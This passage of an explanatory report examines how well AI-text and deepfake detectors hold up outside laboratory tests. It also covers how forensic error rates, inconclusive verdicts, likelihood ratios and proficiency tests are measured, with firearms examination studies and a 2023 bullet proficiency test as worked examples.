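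In Epoch's June 2026 test, Pangram 3.3.2 at its default setting flagged 0 of 495 passages as AI-generated. Each passage was about 500 words long, and 99 well-known writers had published them before ChatGPT existed. For similar writing, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is between 0.6% and 3%, depending on how strongly errors cluster by writer.

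## Whether deepfake detectors work outside the laboratory

Many deepfake detectors have AUCs above 0.95 on their developers' test sets but have often done little better than guessing on media from social networks. Unlike text, video loses detail each time somebody reposts it, so detectors often examine damaged copies. The videos may also come from generators that didn't exist when developers trained the detectors.

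### What a deepfake classifier learns

Like a probe, a deepfake classifier learns from labelled examples and uses whatever separates the fakes from the genuine files, often a trace of how a generator works. Many generators, for example, enlarge a small image, which leaves faint regular patterns in the fine detail. Some detectors look for those patterns, some look for odd changes between frames, and some use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to judge whether the scene looks plausible.

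A new generator may leave different or fainter traces than older ones. Compression can remove even an older generator's traces, because it discards fine detail. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that detectors rely on their signal surviving compression, re-encoding and screen capture. Poor cameras can lead detectors to flag genuine footage as fake, because noise and blur may resemble a generator's traces. Scores can also be unreliable for faces or voices unlike those in the training data.

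A classifier may learn to identify fakes by an incidental feature of its training set, such as a frame rate that only the fakes have. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress on benchmarks to such shortcuts.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the material used to train or test a detector and the material people later use it on. If P(x, y) is the probability of meeting a file x with the correct label y, a test result is at risk whenever

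P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

An error rate is an average over the files a detector meets, so it can change even if the detector doesn't.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, on 271 genuine videos of people speaking and 2,420 fakes from seven generators released in 2025 and 2026. One detector, DFD-FCG, had an AUC of 0.943 on an earlier set of face swaps and talking faces. Its equal error rate there was 12.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it mislabelled 12.3% of genuine videos and 12.3% of fakes. On the new videos, its AUC was 0.498 and its equal error rate was 49.9%. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the detector's scores no longer separated genuine videos from fakes.

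The AUCs of all nine detectors fell, from a range of 0.76–0.94 to 0.44–0.70. The new generators may not explain the whole fall, since the genuine videos also differed between the two sets. The test was also harsh because the detectors had learned to find altered faces, while these fakes were entirely synthetic. But someone checking a suspicious clip doesn't know in advance what kind of fake it might be.

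Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, separated the effect of new generators from that of compression. They built a set of 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake, and simulated repeated reposting on six social media platforms. WaveRep, a detector that uses fine detail, had an AUC of 0.93 before reposting and close to 0.5 after five rounds. The AUC of another detector, Skyra-RL, fell from 0.74 on an older benchmark to 0.63 on the new videos before any reposting. D3, which measures changes between frames, was weak but robust to reposting, with an AUC near 0.69 throughout.

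Low-quality and chaotic footage caused further errors. D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with camera effects such as sensor noise or autofocus that keeps readjusting. Ivy-xDetector, which uses a vision-language model, was only about a third as likely to catch fakes showing surveillance footage, war, crime or disasters as it was to catch other fakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that these fakes look normal because real footage of this kind is also blurry and confused.

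*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with 1,830 genuine crisis videos and 16,056 generated ones. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests, but averaged 0.44 to 0.57 on these videos. In a separate test of detectors based on vision-language models, simulated social sharing reduced the proportion of fakes caught from 46% to 1.4%.

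Ordinary processing reduces detection less for audio, at least in one blind contest. In the *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025), competitors had no access to the test recordings. The best team caught 79% of unprocessed synthetic speech and 67% after compression, resampling and similar changes, while wrongly flagging 5% and 7% of genuine recordings, respectively. The organisers processed only the fakes, so the contest doesn't show whether the same processing would make genuine speech look fake.

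### Tests on media that circulated

All the fakes in those tests came from researchers. The best-known test on fakes that other people made and shared is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. In 2024, users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged each item as possibly fake. Chandra and colleagues labelled the items by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

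| Media | AUC of open-source detectors on their original test sets | AUC of the same detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Accuracy of the best commercial detector on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

The 89% figure for audio is probably too high because some of the labels depended on commercial detectors. When sources couldn't settle a recording's origin, the researchers labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. When the best commercial image detector flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

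The newest test on circulated images and video is *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used 232 political images and 173 political videos shared between 2018 and September 2025. The best detector from academia or government had an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Commercial tools did much better on images, with Reality Defender reaching an accuracy of 93.5% and an AUC of 0.96. However, about 86% of the images were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been about that accurate.

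None of the three commercial tools tested on video was more accurate than a program that labels every video fake, which would be right 81.5% of the time. The published percentages imply that Hive missed 93 of 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged 3 of 32 genuine ones, while AI or Not missed 24 fakes and wrongly flagged 19 genuine videos. Hive's 66% "false acceptance rate" must be the share of fakes that passed as real, because a model that called every video fake scored 0% on that measure. Lin and colleagues instead describe it as a tendency to call real videos fake.

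*ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven audio deepfake detectors on 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures, collected from seven platforms and in 14 languages. The detectors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.67 on this speech, although most had scored above 0.97 on a standard laboratory set. Results also varied greatly by language. One detector's equal error rate was 5% in Hungarian and 54% in Ukrainian, although some languages had few recordings.

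Retraining detectors on field data helps, but possibly only on similar data. When Chandra and colleagues retrained an audio detector on 60% of their collection, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.43 to 0.91. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached an average equal error rate of 3.5% after adding speech from four media platforms to their training data. Li and colleagues trained a detector on that platform speech alone, and its equal error rate on their own recordings was 37%. The training also differed in other ways, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable.

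Collections of circulated media can include only fakes that someone has exposed, which is the same circularity that affects tests of lie detectors. Chandra et al. and Li et al. both left out items they couldn't label confidently. The false-negative rate could therefore be higher than these studies suggest. The false-positive rate on everyday material could be lower, though, because people seldom ask a detection service about obviously genuine videos.

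### Differences between groups of people

Evidence is mixed on whether detectors are less accurate for some demographic groups. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), accuracy was 81.6% for faces that software classified as African American, 87.6% for White faces and 88.9% for Asian faces, with almost no difference between women and men. These figures don't show whether the detectors flagged genuine videos of Black people as fake more often. *BabelFake* (2026) found that most gaps in AUC by sex and ethnicity were below 0.04. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour, but their image detectors were so inaccurate that a difference would have been hard to see.

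*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that two audio detectors had false-positive rates 5.0 and 5.7 percentage points higher for women than for men, even though the training data were balanced by gender. In *DeepFense* (2026), all five detectors trained on one collection made more errors on women. All five trained on another collection, where about 81% of the recordings were of women, made more errors on men. Which gender a detector makes more errors on can therefore depend on the training data, and balancing the data by gender may not remove the bias.

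### NIST's programme and INTERPOL's questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a way for forensic examiners to run such tests themselves. Under the plans for its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* programme, as of August 2026, an examiner starts with a specific forensic question, such as whether an image is authentic, whether a face was swapped, or which part of a picture was altered. The examiner then gathers independent test data that resemble casework, including low-quality surveillance footage and files compressed by social media.

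NIST wants developers to train detectors on older fakes and examiners to test them on both older and newer ones, to measure how well the detectors handle generators absent from the training data. It also wants detectors reassessed periodically against new threats and retested after every software update. A challenge kit will let examiners practise with sample data, scoring software and a guide to designing tests and reporting results. The kit is meant for training, and passing it wouldn't validate a tool for casework.

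This design addresses most of the failures found in field tests, provided the newer fakes are recent enough. NIST's description of its image task lists StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion as data sources, and both date from 2022 or earlier. The seven generators in *DF26* show why a detector that passes a test on images from these two could still fail on current fakes.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has published a guideline with seven questions for agencies choosing a tool:

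- Has anyone other than the developer tested it?
- Does it work on degraded, compressed or manipulated media?
- Can someone explain its results?
- Are the results consistent across users and systems?
- Does it fit into existing procedures for handling evidence?
- Is there a process for updating and revalidating it?
- Who is accountable for keeping unverified tools out?

INTERPOL presents these as options, not recommendations. It warns that current tools flag genuine media as fake just because its quality is poor, and says no tool should work unsupervised. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) similarly advise using free public tools only for an early check. In their study, three classifiers missed many deepfakes, including every one sampled from the video service HeyGen.

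None of INTERPOL's questions is explicitly about the false-positive rate. An examiner can explain clearly why a tool flagged a video even when the video is genuine, so an explanation can't substitute for that rate.

### Why equal AUCs can hide different tools

NIST plans to measure performance with ROC curves and the area under the curve (AUC). A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC reduces the curve to one number. Most of the area lies at false-positive rates far too high for casework.

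Suppose tool A scores 80% of fakes above every genuine video and the other 20% exactly like genuine ones. Tool B scores 80% of genuine videos below every fake and the other 20%, which are grainy, exactly like fakes. Both have an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

At a 1% false-positive rate, tool A catches its 80% of fakes plus 1% of the rest, for a total of 80.2%. Tool B can flag only 5% of the grainy genuine videos, because they make up 20% of all genuine videos. It scores fakes the same way as grainy genuine videos, so it catches only 5% of fakes too. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, tool A still catches 80% of fakes, while tool B catches only 0.5%.

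Real detectors differ in this way too, as the results from Liu and colleagues show:

| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.693 | 1.3% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 0.649 | 3.0% |
| WaveRep | 0.638 | 14.1% |

D3 has the highest AUC of the 18 detectors tested, but at a strict threshold it does about as well as flagging videos at random. WaveRep does best at that threshold, though most of its successes probably come from the 40% of videos that went through only one round of simulated reposting.

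AUC also doesn't measure how well a product performs at the threshold it comes with. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran commercial tools on 79 fake and 21 genuine images, chosen to be difficult. Hive and Reality Defender had nearly equal AUCs, 0.900 and 0.890, but at a threshold of 0.5 Hive caught 24 of the fakes and Reality Defender caught 66. Hive flagged none of the genuine images and Reality Defender flagged two, but 21 images are too few to measure either false-positive rate well.

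The full ROC curve shows detection rates at low false-positive rates, so NIST's method can work if examiners read that end of the curve and have the thousands of genuine files needed to measure it. NIST could ask for the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate, with the threshold fixed before the test, and treat AUC as secondary.

### When a validation result expires

A validation result may no longer hold when something it depended on changes. After a software update or a change of threshold, the laboratory should rerun its tests before using the tool again. If the tool is an online service, the laboratory also needs to know when the company changes the model. Lin and colleagues ran all their tests of commercial detectors within two weeks to limit the effect of updates.

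As with text, a new generator makes only the false-negative rate out of date. New phone cameras or a platform's new compression settings can change the false-positive rate as well. A result from English phone calls, however recent, doesn't show how well a detector works on Ukrainian ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends judging a detector by its weakest result among the relevant conditions, so that a good average doesn't hide a failure on the kind of material being checked.

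The age of a result is only a rough guide to whether it still holds. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that an audio detector was 95.5% accurate in 2021 and 94.5% accurate in 2026, but only about 84% accurate on two newer families of speech generator. So test sets need regular additions, and Microsoft and its partners updated their deepfake benchmark in spring 2026.

If records prove that someone uploaded a video in March 2024, no generator released later could have made it. A detector test on the generators available in early 2024 is therefore still relevant to that video, provided the laboratory uses the same version of the detector and the test files went through compression similar to the video's.

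## Uncertain verdicts, confidence scores and likelihood ratios

An AI detector's measured error rates depend on how researchers count answers between yes and no, such as "Mixed" or "62% AI". Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a forensic method that returns "inconclusive" for every comparison. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0%, the same as those of a method that is always right. Firearms examiners and their critics have argued since 2019 about how to count inconclusive results.

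### How 228 firearms examiners answered

A gun leaves marks on the cartridge case, the metal casing that held the powder and bullet. An examiner compares the marks on different cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired them), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, sent 228 examiners eight comparisons each, using 28 pistols of two models that had been in ordinary use.

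| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

When the examiners gave a definite answer, they were correct on 99.9% of same-gun pairs and 99.1% of different-gun pairs. Across all pairs, including those without a definite answer, they were correct on 93.4% of same-gun pairs and 63.5% of different-gun pairs.

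The second figure falls further because examiners gave far more inconclusives on different-gun pairs. This may be partly because some laboratories, including the FBI's, don't let examiners eliminate a gun on fine marks alone unless they have the gun itself. In Guyll and colleagues' study, 18% of examiners never made an elimination. They answered "inconclusive" on every different-gun pair and on no same-gun pair, so their "inconclusive" in effect meant "different guns".

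### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

The case for never counting an inconclusive as an error is that an examiner errs by making a false claim about the source, and an inconclusive is not a claim about the source. Biedermann, in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, calls it an abstention. Abstaining can also be the sensible choice. If a false identification is 100 times as bad as giving no answer, an examiner with a 2% chance of being wrong should abstain.

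Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive verdict is an error when the marks held enough information for a definite answer. If inconclusives never counted as errors, an examiner could keep a perfect record by avoiding every hard comparison, and an innocent suspect might not get the elimination that would have cleared him. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of examiners in a study, should decide which pairs deserve an inconclusive. Their opponents reply that a panel can be wrong too. If it judged a pair inconclusive, an examiner who correctly eliminated the gun would be marked wrong.

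Swofford and colleagues keep part of Dror and Scurich's idea by separating "correct" from "appropriate". An inconclusive verdict is never correct or incorrect, but it is inappropriate if the laboratory's written criteria for a definite answer were met. The distinction is sensible but only helps where such criteria exist, and fingerprint examiners, for example, have no shared criteria.

Scoring every inconclusive as a mistake gives an upper limit on the error rate, though hardly anyone thinks they all are mistakes. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, recommend a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical tests. Researchers calculate the error rates twice, first counting every inconclusive as an identification and then counting every one as an elimination. Cuellar and colleagues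 applied this to the cartridge cases in a study of 173 examiners by Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. Counting inconclusives as identifications gave a false-positive rate of 51.4% and a false-negative rate of 1.76%, while counting them as eliminations gave rates of 0.92% and 25.6%. These ranges are too wide to establish how good the examiners are, but they show how much uncertainty the published false-positive rate of about 0.9% does not reflect.

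Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, try to narrow the range by asking where the inconclusives come from. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a study are inconclusive. If two of the eight examiners gave all of them, the examiners are responsible. If all eight gave them on the same one of four items, the item is. Real studies lie in between, so Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners (V_E) and between items (V_I), and attribute this share of the inconclusives to the examiners:

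share = V_E / (V_E + V_I)

In the 2011 FBI fingerprint study, the share of inconclusives attributed to examiners was 6.5% for same-source pairs and 15.5% for different-source pairs. For bullets in Monson and colleagues' study, it was 53% for same-source pairs and 74% for different-source pairs, among examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks. Firearms examiners may therefore disagree more than fingerprint examiners about when to abstain, though the fingerprint study may also have used more varied items, which lowers the examiners' share. Luby and Kadane add the examiners' share of inconclusives to the errors and call the result a failure rate. For different-source bullets, the failure rate was 50.7% after they adjusted for which items each examiner saw, compared with an error rate of 0.8%.

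The method works badly for examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks. They nearly always gave the same answer to different-source pairs, so there was little variation to divide up, and the examiners' share of it was 25% by one calculation and 99.5% by another. Biedermann also asks how a proportion of inconclusives can be errors if no single inconclusive can be one. That is a fair objection to calling them errors, but the variation is still worth knowing because it indicates whether a different examiner would have given an answer.

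A court or a school mostly needs to know how strong a verdict is as evidence, and this can be measured without deciding whether an inconclusive verdict is an error. Guyll and colleagues calculate a likelihood ratio for each verdict, which is the rate at which examiners gave it to same-gun pairs divided by the rate for different-gun pairs. For an identification, their estimate is 177. For an inconclusive verdict, it is (59/911) / (323/900), or 0.18, so examiners gave that verdict about five and a half times as often when the guns were different. An inconclusive verdict is therefore modest evidence in the suspect's favor, but Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may present it as evidence of guilt.

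These ratios are rough. An inconclusive verdict favoured different guns over the same gun by a factor of 3 for one pistol model and 56 for the other. Cuellar and colleagues reject the ratios, partly because the study's materials and examiners weren't representative of casework and its confidence intervals didn't account for differences between individual guns. Error rates can be much higher in other tests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a firearms proficiency test with a false-positive rate of nearly 20%.

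### "Mixed" verdicts from AI detectors

In Epoch AI's test, counting "Mixed" as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate on style-imitating AI passages from 10.1% to 6.1%, a difference of 12 passages out of 297. Epoch counted "Mixed" as a miss because none of the passages was partly written by a human. A teacher who looked into every "Mixed" essay would have caught those 12.

Anyone who counts "Mixed" as a detection on AI text must also count it as a false positive on human text. Doing so did not change Pangram's false-positive rate in Epoch's test, where no human passage was labelled "Mixed". On the 2022 admissions essays, it raised the false-positive rate from about 0.1% to 2.8%.

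The two studies together give a rough likelihood ratio for each label. Pangram labeled 90% of the imitations and about 0.1% of the human admissions essays "AI", a ratio of about 900. It labeled 4% of the imitations and about 2.7% of the human essays "Mixed", a ratio of about 1.5. Neither ratio is reliable, because the texts were of different kinds and the versions of Pangram may have differed. But they suggest that "Mixed" may be almost no evidence that AI wrote the whole essay. Testing whether it is evidence that AI wrote part of an essay would require essays with known mixed authorship.

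Other detectors also give in-between answers. In 2024, Turnitin began showing an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%, because low scores were more often wrong. Human experts do this too. In one study, handwriting examiners could answer "probably" as well as "definitely", and only definite wrong answers counted as errors. Kukucka (2022) objected to this in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend the study, answering that examiners say "probably" to express weaker support. That is true, but a jury or a disciplinary panel may still act on a "probably", so studies should also report how often "probably" answers are wrong.

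### What "98% AI" means

The meaning of a percentage is often less clear than that of "Mixed", even though a percentage looks more precise. According to Schnell, "98% AI-generated" could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of its sentences that look like AI, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. The difference matters to a student because a share of sentences doesn't measure how likely the detector is to be right about any of them.

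A score is calibrated if it can be taken at face value as a probability:

P(AI | score = s) = s

To check whether a detector's scores are calibrated, researchers group texts by score and count how many in each group were written by AI. Of 1,000 texts that score about 0.8, about 800 should be AI. Calibrated scores can still be uninformative. If AI wrote 10% of a set of essays, a program that gives every essay a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which essays AI wrote.

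Jabarian and Imas's results suggest that Originality.ai's scores were not calibrated. The best threshold for novels was 0.003, so a larger share of the AI excerpts than of the human ones scored between 0.003 and 0.5. If the scores were calibrated for equal numbers of AI and human texts, most excerpts in that range would have been human.

Calibration also holds only for a particular base rate. Suppose a score of 98% is calibrated for a collection in which AI wrote half the texts. A text with that score has 49 to 1 odds of being AI-written, and because the collection was evenly split, the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 49 gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. In a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the same score gives a probability of 33%.

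### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A detector could avoid this problem by reporting the likelihood ratio itself and leaving the base rate to the user. Researchers run it on many human and AI texts with known origins and plot how the scores in each group are distributed. For a text with score s, the likelihood ratio is the height of the AI curve at s divided by the height of the human curve:

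LR(s) = f_AI(s) / f_human(s)

The user then multiplies by the prior odds, the odds that AI wrote the text before anyone saw the score:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose human essays score 20 on average and AI essays 50, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A detector that flags everything above 40 would catch 84% of AI essays and wrongly flag 2.3% of human ones.

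| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI if the base rate is 10% | Probability of AI if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (above 40) | 37 | 80% | 27% |
| Score of 41 | 6 | 40% | 6% |
| Score of 45 | 20 | 69% | 17% |
| Score of 60 | 1,808 | 99.5% | 95% |

The flag's likelihood ratio of 37 averages over strong and weak cases, so it overstates the evidence about sixfold for a student whose essay scored 41. Biedermann makes the same complaint about ratios calculated from examiners' verdicts. An "identification" gets the same ratio whether the fingerprint was clear, with 20 matching features, or smeared, with fewer than ten. He wants examiners to stop giving verdicts about the source and instead report, on a continuous scale, how strongly the features support each explanation. He credits Morrison (2022, *A plague on both your houses*) and others with pointing out that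 a complete scheme of this kind already exists, and cites worked examples for voices and fingerprints. Such a scheme removes the dispute over inconclusives, because weak evidence gets a ratio near 1.

High ratios need particular care. In the example, only about 1 human essay in 30,000 would score above 60, so a test on 1,000 human essays would probably contain none. The figure of 1,808 then comes from the assumed bell curve, not from observed scores. Even if none of the 1,000 essays scored above 60, the true share of human essays that do could still be 0.3%. About 16% of AI essays score above 60, so the data alone support a ratio of only about 50 for scores in that range. The human curve also has to be based on writers like the one in question.

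### Checking likelihood ratios with Cllr

The usual measure of whether a system's likelihood ratios are any good is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It penalises each ratio according to how far it points in the wrong direction:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over AI texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human texts]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that provides no evidence, because it always reports a ratio of 1, scores 1. Users would be better off ignoring a system that scores above 1. A ratio of 20 receives a penalty of 0.07 if AI wrote the text and 4.4 if a person did.

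A detector that is right 20 times out of 21, for both human and AI texts, should report a likelihood ratio of 20 when it points to AI and 1/20 when it points to a person. This gives a Cllr of 0.28. If the maker exaggerates these ratios to 1,000 and 1/1,000, the Cllr rises to 0.48. At ten million and one ten-millionth, it is 1.11, which is worse than providing no evidence (a Cllr of 1). The AUC is the same in all three cases because the exaggeration doesn't change the order of the scores.

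Cllr penalizes overstated evidence, which AUC can't do. But because Cllr is a single number, a bad value doesn't show whether the detector separates the two groups poorly or only overstates the evidence. Swofford and colleagues advise against relying on any summary that doesn't let readers reconstruct the full table of verdicts.

### Putting ratings and scores on one curve

People can't produce a likelihood ratio as a program does, but they can say how sure they are. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) proposes removing "inconclusive" as an answer in tests. Examiners would have to choose identification or elimination for every pair and rate their confidence, which gives an eight-point scale from sure identification to sure elimination. Researchers first count only the surest identifications as positives, then add the next rating on the scale, and so on. This gives seven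 pairs of detection rate and false-positive rate, which trace a ROC curve. Researchers can therefore plot a person and a program that judge the same items on one graph.

The three verdicts in Guyll and colleagues' study give two points on an ROC curve. If only identifications count as positive, examiners detect 93.4% of same-gun pairs with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If inconclusives count too, they detect 99.9% with a false-positive rate of 36%. The competing ways of scoring an inconclusive are therefore two thresholds for the same examiners. The study can't show how well examiners would have done on the 382 pairs they called inconclusive, which forced ratings would measure.

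Critics of forced choice say that a test without an "inconclusive" option doesn't resemble casework, where examiners may abstain. Albright would use confidence ratings in casework too, and convert each examiner's rating into a probability of being right, based on that examiner's own test results. His curves come from a mathematical model, and much of his evidence that confidence predicts accuracy comes from research on eyewitnesses. He also accepts that the conversion could fail on cartridge cases more damaged than those in the test. Similarly, a teacher whose confidence was reliable on essays by an older chatbot could be overconfident about essays by a newer one.

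One teacher's confidence rating of 7 may mean the same as another's 5, so researchers should draw an ROC curve for each teacher before averaging. Ratings are also coarse. If a teacher gives the top rating to 3% of human essays, researchers can't measure how much AI text that teacher would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

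## Proficiency tests, announced and blind

Even if a crime laboratory passes every proficiency test it takes, its examiners' error rate may still be unknown. Proficiency tests check individual examiners and laboratories, whereas black-box studies measure how well the method works. Scurich and Albright compare a proficiency test to a calibration check on an instrument. Nobody should trust an instrument that fails the check, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field.

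Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a company that sells proficiency tests to laboratories, warns that the results don't establish an error rate for a whole discipline. Lawyers often cite them in court anyway as evidence that an examiner is good. Firearms examiners' error rates on CTS tests were generally 1% or less until 2023, when about a fifth of the answers to the hard questions on one test were false identifications.

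### The 2023 bullet test

CTS released test 23-5262 in October 2023. Each set contained seven bullets. CTS described three of them, together called item 1, as test shots from a suspect's pistol, and the other four, items 2 to 5, as bullets found at a crime scene. None of those four came from the suspect's pistol. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from another pistol with the same class characteristics, which are features shared by all guns of a design, such as the calibre and the number of grooves in the barrel. Examiners could tell these bullets from item 1 only by their fine marks. Item 4 came from a pistol with a different kind of rifling, so a trained examiner should have ruled it out quickly.

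CTS received results from 280 participants, one of whom left out the answer for item 4.

| Answer | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 5 | Item 4 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (wrong) | 57 | 51 | 53 | 1 |
| Elimination (right) | 88 | 92 | 92 | 275 |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 137 | 135 | 3 |

On the three hard items, 161 of 840 answers (19%) were false identifications. Only 433 of the answers were definite, and 37% of those were wrong, slightly more than the 35% that Scurich and Albright give as the upper figure. Including the easy item would lower the 37% to 23% (162 of 709), even though performance on the hard items would be unchanged.

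The 161 errors came from only 61 people, an average of 2.6 each. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from one gun, so an examiner who saw that they matched would tend to give all three the same answer. This made the test closer to one hard question put to 280 people than to 840 separate questions, and 22% of the participants got at least part of it wrong.

### Why the examiners got it wrong

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) appointed a committee to investigate. The committee found no sign that CTS had mixed up the bullets, and it attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions (AFTE, 2024).

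Four examiners explained how they had made false identifications. One had taken CTS tests since 1998 without an error and had never answered "inconclusive". This examiner spent nearly ten hours on the test, felt that a definite answer ought to be possible, and wrongly identified item 5. A colleague who knew the examiner's answer agreed with it.

Another examiner spent 32 hours on the bullets and planned to answer "inconclusive" on all three hard items. Three days before the deadline, the examiner's laboratory added a note to its manual saying that the accrediting body treats an inconclusive answer on a proficiency test as an "unexpected" result. The examiner took this to mean that only definite answers would pass, and chose identification as the nearest definite answer. A newly qualified examiner also believed that "inconclusive" wasn't an option on a test.

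AFTE's survey of participants drew 119 usable responses, 15 of them from people who had made false identifications. Of the 13 who had wrongly identified item 2, eight admitted relying on something other than the marks, and five of those eight had assumed that some of the bullets must match. The easily eliminated item may have encouraged this assumption by making the others look like the intended matches. But only about a quarter of the people who made errors responded, and they already knew they had been wrong, so the proportions are unreliable.

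The bullets were also a problem. The committee scanned ten test sets with an instrument that scores the similarity of two bullets from 0 to 1. In one set, the bullets from the suspect's pistol scored 0.22 to 0.24 against each other and 0.15 to 0.21 against bullets from the other pistol. The sets differed in difficulty. Items 2, 3 and 5 scored 0.49 to 0.62 against each other in one set and 0.15 to 0.27 in another.

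AFTE recommended better training, clearer laboratory policies and stricter quality control at CTS. Scurich and Albright think the inquiry focused too much on the examiners' failures and too little on the discipline and its tests. If bullets from one gun don't reliably carry the same marks, examiners have little basis for linking a bullet to a gun. Examiners may expect a match even more strongly in casework, where police often submit bullets with a suspect's gun.

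These explanations could both be true, and the errors would still matter. About half the participants answered "inconclusive", which is the right response to poorly marked bullets. Pressure to be definite explains why others didn't, but examiners can face that pressure in real cases too. AFTE is more convincing about the single identification of item 4, which Scurich and Albright call inexplicable. That participant wrote in their conclusion that a second gun had fired the bullet, so they probably entered the wrong answer by mistake.

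AFTE also has good reason to oppose treating the result as the whole discipline's error rate. In the United States, 18 of 195 participants (9%) made at least one error, compared with 43 of 84 (51%) elsewhere. CTS can't tell whether all participants are practising examiners, and some may have been trainees. The 9% is more relevant to an American laboratory than the overall 22%, but AFTE acknowledges that even the American result was far worse than on earlier tests.

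### Easy questions and majority answers

The usual low error rates on CTS tests partly reflect easy questions. Scurich and Albright cite a federal commission's account in which the president of CTS acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, scores bunch at the top (a ceiling effect) and can't separate an excellent examiner from a barely adequate one. On item 4, for example, 98% of participants were right, including nearly all of those who got the other bullets wrong.

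Short tests make it even harder to estimate an examiner's error rate. An examiner who gets each hard comparison wrong 20% of the time, independently, still has a 41% chance of getting four out of four right (0.8⁴). After 25 years of annual four-question tests without a mistake, an examiner has answered only 100 questions. The 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate is then 3%, and it applies only to questions as easy as those on the tests.

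Harder tests can be more realistic. Three laboratories tried the 2023 test before its release, and one said it was the most difficult proficiency test it had ever received, but also more like casework. The laboratories answered "inconclusive" on eight of the nine hard comparisons. This didn't worry CTS, because some laboratories don't allow eliminations when the class characteristics agree.

For the same reason, CTS accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as satisfactory answers on the hard items. Scurich and Albright describe this as partly consensus scoring, which grades people by their agreement with the group. If CTS had accepted only the most common answer, "inconclusive", it would have marked all 272 correct eliminations as wrong. Consensus scoring can identify outliers when nobody knows the right answer, but CTS knew which gun had fired each bullet. If a group of teachers all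 distrusted fluent essays by second-language writers, consensus scoring would give them all full marks for flagging such essays.

A proficiency test for AI detection could avoid at least one of the problems with the bullets. Every teacher can receive an identical copy of an essay, so differences in their answers can't come from differences in the material.

### Houston's mock cases

Someone who knows about a test may take extra care, or try to guess what the tester wants. A blind test avoids this by making the test item look like ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, began doing this with its firearms examiners in December 2015. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe the procedure:

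1. The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the examiners, invents a case like those the Houston police usually send.
2. Staff create the evidence with guns that the police are about to destroy, guns that employees own, or guns from the laboratory's collection.
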